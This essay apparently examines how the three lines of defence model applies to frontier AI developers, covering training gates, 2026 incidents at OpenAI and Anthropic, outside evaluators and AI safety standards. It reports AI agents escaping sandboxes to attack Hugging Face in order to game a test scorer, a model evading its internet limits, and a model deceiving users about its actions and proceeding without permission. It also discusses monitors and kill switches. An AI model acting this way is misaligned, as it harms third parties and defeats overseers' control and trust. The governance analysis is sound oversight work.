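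A safety case for training may be easier to challenge than one for release, even though nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. To release a model, a developer may have to show that it cannot or will not do something, which is very hard to prove. Before training, the developer can argue that even if the model misbehaves, it can't get out of its sandbox, a monitor will notice the attempt, and somebody will stop the run in time. A reviewer can test each part of that argument. The sandbox is the weakest part, because it must hold a model more capable than any that has attacked it so far.

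OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to break its limits as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which the guidelines do not appear to do. This is a good suggestion, because the company can learn from a failed attempt what a stronger model may soon be able to do.

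In November OpenAI connected the proposal to a technical control. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. The job also needs an identification number from a central system called Control Room, which checks whether the job may continue before the model produces more output. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail.

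This is much better than a rule that researchers have to remember, but a link to a safety case does not show that the case fits the job. One safety case might cover hundreds of experiments, some of which may differ from what the approvers had in mind. Internal auditors could pick 30 jobs at random, compare the tools each model had with those in the approved case, and report any differences to the board.

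### How OpenAI and Anthropic acted in 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements.

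GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the incident, raised a separate concern. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused all work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It treated uncertainty as a reason to pause, which is how a gate should work. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability.

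OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the rollout two days later, 27 days after the pause. It judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and published some of its evidence. In tests that used known tricks for getting around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

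These are large improvements, but 8.5% is still about one request in twelve. A second-line reviewer would want to know how many of those requests the other safeguards caught, and whether Astra behaved well in the second test because it detected that it was being tested. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card at launch, which left outsiders little time to question the evidence before the rollout.

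Later in September, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* (2026) reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

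In August OpenAI had already written that its safety, security and research teams would receive the most serious alerts and had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long. OpenAI detected the problem well but handled the decision poorly. Sending an alert to three teams leaves each of them free to assume that another will act, a long-standing criticism of the three lines model. It would have been better to name one person on call who had to stop the run.

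OpenAI then paused certain training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* (2026). Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, lets the company cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone or something still has to give that order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system.

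At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a case separate from the training pause. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It was not always truthful with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

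On 31 August, Anthropic gave its own account of halting cybersecurity evaluations and pausing training environments. The concern may have come from its review of past tests, which had found unintended internet access, but the origin of each pause is less clear than in the Astra case. Pausing some training environments is a smaller step than the decisions reserved for its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, so they may not have had to approve it.

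| Event | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Who checked the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Not public, though it followed the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Not public |
| Pause of some Astra work | Internal testers and experts | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Not public; OpenAI planned outside tests of the model |
| Astra's Critical rating and release | Internal testers and experts | OpenAI's leadership under its framework, without naming anyone | Not public |
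| OpenAI's September training pause | A monitoring system, then a human reviewer | Not public | Not public |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers during internal testing | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations and paused environments | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's testers and researchers were evidently able to raise concerns that changed what the company did. This is the best public evidence so far that something like a second line works there. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Sam Altman described it as a normal business decision about a model that would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest both favored shelving it. A harder test would be whether the safety team could stop a model that customers loved.

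No comparable evidence exists for the third line. A developer doesn't have to name its decision-makers publicly, but its board and auditors need to know who they are. An auditor at OpenAI should probably begin with the restart on 28 August. The company had held back a very expensive run until it met new requirements, and whoever judged that it had met them may also have been waiting for the run to begin.

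The public learned of the August pause because OpenAI chose to announce it. A White House official told Axios that the company had also voluntarily informed the administration. Since November, four outside assessors have had agreements to examine OpenAI's safeguards during training and internal use, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

By then OpenAI had some form of control at all five points in a model's life. It had introduced or tightened most of these controls within four months, usually after something had gone wrong.

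### The cost of delay and the cost of late discovery

Researchers who object that gates slow them down are right. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it had to examine research jobs one by one before they could resume. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a monitored model uses to produce output. With a fixed amount of computing power, a team that could have run 100 identical experiments without monitoring could run about 83 with it.

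Some of the work that stops is safety research, which often needs the most capable models, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new environments first. The more careful company also loses ground to competitors unless they show similar restraint. Mowshowitz observed that the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position, and he suggested that Anthropic hold back its own next large models in return.

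Problems also do more damage when they are found late. When OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on the records of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, so a person could have taken a whole day to decide what to do and still prevented the breach.

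The replay makes the new system look somewhat better than it is, since OpenAI built it knowing what had happened. But the incident led to a two-week pause anyway, and it damaged another company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. A fair comparison is therefore between planned delays and the unplanned ones that follow an incident, and it is no longer clear that the planned delays are longer.

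A delay hurts the developer, while an escape may hurt strangers. Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Sean Heelan, who thinks that OpenAI treats its training as something that must happen and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan would allow the training only if the company could guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some risk of damage if the damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. Mowshowitz's position seems more workable, though it requires someone to estimate the worst case before the run, and the first line shouldn't be the only one to do so.

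Companies can make gates less burdensome without removing them. If a developer that runs thousands of small experiments required three executives' signatures for each one, the executives would soon sign without reading. The developer could instead approve whole classes of experiments in advance, with a limit on the model's abilities and access, and review only the runs that exceed the limit.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He argued that the company rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and that rules alone would not fix this. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, adding gates would not help much if the deadlines stayed the same, because reviewers at five gates could be as rushed as reviewers at one. A developer could deal with this by announcing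 a release date only after the second line has finished its review, so that a missing test would not delay a publicly announced release.

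## Outside evaluators, government institutes and auditors as further lines

Since 2025, developers have let in more outside reviewers, who don't share the developers' deadlines as internal reviewers do. Some test a model and others examine the company. It isn't obvious whether any of them should count as another line in the three lines model, a question that also came up earlier in banking.

### A fourth line for banks

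Arndorfer and Minto proposed that banks treat external auditors and supervisors (the officials who inspect banks for the state) as a fourth line of defence. Both would stay outside the bank but have a set role in its control system and regularly exchange information with its internal auditors. Two failures show why this might help. At Société Générale, control staff asked about Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorized trades several times but never challenged his false answers forcefully enough. At UBS, internal auditors found weaknesses at the desk that traded US mortgage securities, then took months to finish their report. A supervisor in regular contact with those auditors might have heard about the weaknesses in time to act.

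Arndorfer and Minto limit their proposal to finance, where a single failure can spread through the whole system and the state already inspects companies closely. Frontier AI developers can also harm people who have no dealings with them, but no state inspects them the way it inspects a large bank. A fourth line at a developer would therefore consist mostly of people the developer had invited.

Adding lines can blur responsibility, which is already a common complaint about the three lines model. A supervisor who helped shape a bank's controls may also be reluctant to call them inadequate. Arndorfer and Minto themselves warn that poor communication among internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors could create new problems.

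The IIA's 2020 text avoids some of this by placing outsiders beside the lines without numbering them. This suits AI developers better because calling evaluators a fourth line would suggest that they are a permanent part of the company's defences, when the company can often end the arrangement.

### Four outside roles

Outsiders differ in whom they work for and what they can do if they find a problem.

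| Role | Client | Access | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | The developer, even if it pays nothing | Whatever the contract allows | Outside the chain of command, but the developer chooses them | Can publish within the contract's limits |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | A government | Models, often before release, by agreement | Don't need the developer's money but need its cooperation | Can warn the developer and the government, but not block a release |
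| Auditors of compliance with a safety framework | The developer or its board, sometimes because a law requires an audit | Records, interviews and some technical evidence | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Can report that the developer broke its own rules |
| Regulators | The public, through the law | Whatever the law lets them demand | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Can impose penalties or order changes where the law allows |

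A government institute may have information about hostile states that a nonprofit can't get. But it depends on the developer for early access, which gives testers time to find problems before launch. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK institutes and with private evaluators, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

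### Testing a model and auditing a company

Suppose outside testers find that a new model can't break into a hospital's network. They have learned about the model, but not whether the company would have held it back if the attack had worked. An auditor might discover that executives approved the release two days before the test results arrived. She could establish this from emails without knowing anything about hacking, and the early approval would be just as worrying if the model turned out to be harmless.

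The outside checks that developers describe mostly test the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models", which leaves out the company's procedures. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. This access was generous for testing a model, but it wouldn't show whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework.

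METR disclosed at the top of its account of the test that OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the text. A security team has good reason to check such a text for secrets, but it is harder to see why people responsible for the company's image should have to approve it.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the settings tested. Testing by outside evaluators can also cause problems. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. Such tests sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so the testers need containment as good as the developer's. They also need good security. METR disclosed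 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Some outside work falls between testing a model and auditing a company. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Another exercise like this, by a METR employee and someone from Redwood, took place at OpenAI, and METR published the results in October 2026. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. In the broader pilot for METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. The pilot comes close to assessing each company, but only for the risk that the company's AI agents act against its intentions.

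### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an outsider's precise questions can prompt a developer to recheck its claims. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained Claude Opus 4 in a way that made its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

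METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by privately interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models either. The review therefore relied largely on Anthropic's own statements, though the correction about training shows that questioning can make those statements more accurate.

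In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had written that none of 16 employees surveyed believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR couldn't tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding or pressed people towards the convenient answer. It recommended replacing the survey with tests that would put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

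Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but METR only had to rephrase one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training. METR said the change did not affect its main conclusions. It wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. This would be an improvement, because readers can't know how many reviews have been vetoed.

Timing is a harder problem to solve. METR began its official review on 11 February and published it on 12 March, when customers were already using the model. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Evidence from public use isn't available to whoever decides whether to release a model in the first place.

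In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests. METR's reviews of two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report came out on 20 October and 5 November, after it had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Reviews on this schedule can improve the next report, but they come too late to inform most releases.

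### The outside reports on the Hugging Face incident

METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and both published reports in August 2026. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked rather than at stealing the answers. Securing the answers better would therefore not have addressed the main cause. OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion by itself, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe it.

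Such an investigation needs more than logs. METR's proposed method includes interviewing employees and studying which training conditions may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Employees will only help if they feel safe doing so. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, Mowshowitz reports, had been closely involved with METR's report. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

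Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance what staff may share and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the list.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and the debate then turned to what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they were worried about their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

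The talks also covered ways to stop leaks. One was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, which would make a frank interview nearly impossible. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but leave fewer people available to do the work.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, whereas seven months earlier it could have blocked METR's review altogether. Anthropic can require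 narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR does. It is reasonable to start a new evaluator on a small task. Making publication depend on approval is less reasonable, because a new evaluator that hopes to move up a tier already has a reason to soften its criticism.

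Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and an examiner who finds something dangerous is backed by the state's powers, while METR can only publish its findings.

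Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the comparison because there are too few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with what they are allowed to read. He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs even more people, with a counterpart for every role on the development team. By that standard, nobody could audit a frontier developer soon. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should pay for more staff, but people with the right skills can also work for the developers. Until the teams are larger, it would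 be more honest for them to examine a few subjects thoroughly and list the rest as unexamined.

Evaluators who share an office with the people they judge may also become too fond of them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports Chiodo's description of auditors who enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticize their new friends, and quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it's hard to give them that access without risking capture. Rotating the evaluators every year or so would help, though each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works.

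OpenAI moved later and offered less, signing agreements on 16 November with four organizations for the first phase of its program. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, but this is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so it seems closer to first-line support than to external assurance.

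Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of the pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they may talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce may not publish its findings on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased model.

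Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a good provision because it at least lets readers know where the gaps are.

Outside evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025. Even an honest evaluator at Accenture would know that colleagues could lose a large customer over a harsh report. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie in an open letter.

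Nonprofits that raise their own funds avoid this problem, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with some of them. But donations may not pay for permanent teams at every developer. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators, or sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel after a bad report. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose the evaluator, much as it can already approve the reviewers it requests for a Risk Report.

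### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

OpenAI's pilots did not check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues propose in detail how an independent outsider could do this. They expect such reviews to make compliance more likely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect costs, security risks and damage to the company's reputation, which practices from other industries could partly reduce.

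"Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" covers six practical questions: who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect development and release, and when reviews take place. For each question, it offers a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. A developer can therefore start, for instance, with a reviewer who checks only whether the required tests were done before each release, and let the reviewer interview staff in later years.

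Like an internal auditor, a compliance reviewer can only check a company against its own commitments, so a lax framework is easy to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a wider audit, in which auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with outside standards. It describes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The wider audit is more useful, but the standards it needs mostly don't exist yet, so developers could begin with a compliance review, which needs only the framework and the records.

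Illinois will make some of these checks mandatory by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as instead trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. The Illinois rule guarantees independent review, but an annual audit will often cover several models that customers have already used for months. California's approach depends heavily on whether officials have enough expertise to question a developer's evidence, and the Carnegie report calls on the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

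### Combined assurance

Combined assurance helps a board find out whether all of the company's main risks are being checked. The company lists those risks, records who checks each one, and plans the checks together. This is useful when a board receives reports from a government institute, two evaluators, a security firm and its own auditors, because it can easily assume that so many reports cover everything. The chief audit executive is well placed to draw up the list, since a manager may be tempted to show every risk as covered.

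Take an invented developer that receives 140 days of independent checking a year. The table counts only days worked by internal auditors and outsiders.

| Risk | Who checks it now | Days now | Days under the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers underestimate a model's hacking ability | Government institute and hired evaluator | 40 + 40 | 40 + 15 |
| Someone steals a model | Security firm and internal audit | 30 + 30 | 30 + 15 |
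| A model breaks its limits during internal use | Only the team that built the monitor | 0 | 25, by the hired evaluator |
| Staff skip a step in the safety framework | Only the second line | 0 | 15, by internal audit |

The map shows that the institute and the evaluator give the same model much the same hacking tasks, while no independent party has tested the monitor. The board asks the evaluator to spend 15 days repeating a sample of the institute's tasks and trying a few that the institute leaves out. The evaluator spends the other 25 days attacking the monitor. Internal audit stops asking engineers the questions about access rights that the security firm has just asked them, and uses the 15 days this frees to check whether each release followed the framework. The new plan still takes 140 days in total and adds independent checks for two risks that had none.

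The board can't reassign the institute's 40 days, because the institute works for the government and may test something else next year. The plan therefore depends on the institute telling the developer what it intends to test and what it found. Asking the same engineers for the same documents three times is clearly wasteful, but some repetition is useful. If a model might be able to shut down a hospital, it is worth having two teams try to make it do so, preferably by different methods.

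Each entry on the map should record what the checker examined, when, and on what evidence. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would count as a check on that model's abilities, but not on how OpenAI decided to release it. Two entries may also depend on the same information. If Anthropic's second line and METR had both accepted the company's first answer about training pressure, a map would have shown two independent checks even though both were wrong for the same reason.

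Several of OpenAI's November pilots covered misaligned behaviour, but none covered the company's compliance with its own framework. OpenAI's board could fill that gap without waiting for the next round of negotiations by hiring a compliance reviewer who reports to its Safety and Security Committee.

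## Three-lines roles in standards, codes and audit guidance

Besides a developer's own safety framework, a compliance reviewer could use documents published by governments, standards bodies and auditors. Several of these documents divide the work of managing AI risk much as the three lines model does, though most don't name the model.

Whether a document names the three lines model matters little. A binding rule that stops the head of research from also running the risk team strengthens the second line more than a voluntary recommendation to adopt the model.

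This section compares five documents. The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) describes how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organization, followed in December 2023. The IIA updated its AI auditing framework in 2024. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

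| Document | Whom it covers | Status | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that signed it | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding law | The company every year, and the EU's AI Office |
| NIST framework and playbook | Any organization that wants to use them | Voluntary | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organization that adopts it | Voluntary, unless a customer insists on it | The company's own auditors, and an outside certifier if it wants a certificate |
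| IIA AI auditing framework | Internal auditors | Guidance | Nobody |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Voluntary | Each company's board committee and external auditor |

### The EU code's four responsibilities

The Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic risk", the EU's term for the danger of very large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Commitment 8, signatories define who manages these risks, give those people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The four responsibilities named in Measure 8.1 match the three lines model almost exactly.

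The governing body oversees how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk through a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee. An independent council can do this instead. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee both seem suitable for this role.

In the first line, the executives who run research or product development own and manage the risks that their work creates, and they delegate lower-level responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products. This structure is close to Schuett's 2022 chart. The risk owners also manage the response to serious incidents, often against a short deadline. If a signatory's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company normally has to send the authorities a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

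The code assigns support and monitoring, the second line's job, to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer or a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". That executive is also responsible for conducting risk assessments.

Assurance covers the third line and the outsiders who supplement it. A chief audit executive or head of internal audit tells the board, or an independent council, whether the company's risk management is adequate. An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports this person, as does external assurance where appropriate.

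A signatory has to define all four responsibilities, but it doesn't have to assign them in exactly this way. The code presumes that a company has fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it follows the whole arrangement, as appropriate for the risks of its models. A company that uses another arrangement would have to persuade the AI Office, part of the European Commission, that its responsibilities are just as clear. The general rule also lists internal and external assurance providers only "if available". A developer without internal auditors can therefore sign the code, though it gives up the easiest way to show that it complies.

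Most large developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but has to show that it complies by other means.

### How much independence the code requires

Under the clearest independence rule in Commitment 8, the executive in charge of support and monitoring (the second line) must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core activity that could produce systemic risk. This is stricter than the IIA's current text, which lets any organization blend the first and second lines.

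But the rule covers only the executive. The analysts who work for her could come from the research department and later return to it, and she could depend on that department for data and computing power. The rule also doesn't stop her from approving releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might therefore pass this part of the test, provided the officer does not run research. It is less clear whether the officer is senior enough, since the code calls for a member of executive management and Anthropic describes the officer only as a designated member of staff.

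Measure 8.1 is vague about the third line. It bars the second-line executive from other work, but doesn't apply the same rule to the person who provides assurance. It also accepts a "relevant sub-committee" in place of a chief audit executive, and requires only that internal assurance activities be "appropriate". A company could therefore call a group of managers its equivalent of internal audit and argue that it had met the code, even though the IIA would class that group's reports to the board as management reporting.

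The requirements are lighter for smaller companies, where one board member can take charge of oversight. Someone in executive management must still support and monitor risk management, but that person may also run research or product development. For assurance, the board itself periodically assesses the company's risk management, for instance by approving the assessment of its safety framework. This is a reasonable concession to a company with 40 employees, but a small company can still build a dangerous model, and its board has no independent source for the assurance it is supposed to receive.

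The other two measures could close some of these gaps. Under Measure 8.2, the management bodies make sure that everyone with a responsibility has appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is important because a second-line team that suspects the builders' elicitation was weak can't repeat their tests without it, and at most developers the builders want all of it.

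Measure 8.3 lists signs of a healthy risk culture. Staff can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risk are independent enough, and have the right incentives, to do it without bias. In anonymous surveys, staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. An employee who speaks too freely to an outside evaluator such as METR is less clearly protected, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 suggests that this gap matters. These signs are only examples, so a company could lack several and still argue that its culture is healthy.

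### How the EU can check

A company must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The company must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year after putting a model on the market, it must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. OpenAI's promise of an annual assessment probably comes from this requirement. The code lets the company choose who does the assessment.

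Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management, and give this information to the AI Office on request. An official could ask OpenAI who decided to restart its largest training run on 28 August 2026 and what the second line had advised. The public can't request this information, and companies have to publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

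According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing the code does not prove that a company has complied with the law, so officials may still examine a signatory whose framework looks complete. It is too early to know whether they will check that people do the work their job titles describe.

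### NIST, ISO and the IIA

NIST came closest to recommending the three lines model by name. In the 2022 draft of the playbook that accompanies its framework, it suggested the three lines as one way to organize challenges to decisions about AI. NIST kept the suggestion in the playbook it released with the final framework in 2023, but only as an option alongside model audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST added that a traditional three-lines approach may be impractical for smaller organizations, which could encourage effective challenge in other ways.

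The framework consists of outcomes for an organization to aim at. For example, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, the organization documents roles and lines of communication, and regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. That last outcome would give a frontier developer some of what it needs from a second line, because people other than a model's builders would also judge it. But the internal experts could report to the same executive as the builders, and the framework has no equivalent of a chief audit executive who reports to the board. No one checks whether a company that says it uses the framework has achieved any of the outcomes.

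ISO/IEC 42001 is more demanding because it sets requirements. Top management must assign responsibilities for AI, including making sure that the organization's AI management system meets the standard and reporting to top management on how well the system works. The organization must also audit the system at planned intervals, choosing auditors who will be objective and impartial.

In ISO/IEC 42001, an "internal audit" is an exercise that the organization carries out, not necessarily a permanent function as it is in the three lines model, and its results go to the relevant managers. A compliance officer from another department could do the audit in two weeks and report to the head of AI. In the three lines model, that is second-line work. A company can therefore meet the standard's internal audit requirement without a third line.

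Unlike the NIST framework, certification involves an outside body, which audits the company before issuing a certificate and checks it again while the certificate is valid. But the company chooses the scope of its management system, so the certificate might cover a chatbot for business customers and leave out the training of new models. The certifier judges whether the management system works, not whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

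The IIA's AI auditing framework is the only one of the five built around the three lines model. The IIA organized it into governance, management and internal audit, which correspond to the board, the first two lines and the third line. The three lines played no key role in the first version. Auditors can use the current version to work out whom to interview and which controls to examine.

But the IIA wrote it for auditors at any organization that uses AI, from insurers to hospitals. It is little help in deciding whether a tester at a frontier developer tried hard enough to draw out a model's hacking ability. It also assumes the organization has an internal audit function, which several of these developers may lack.

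### The White House accord

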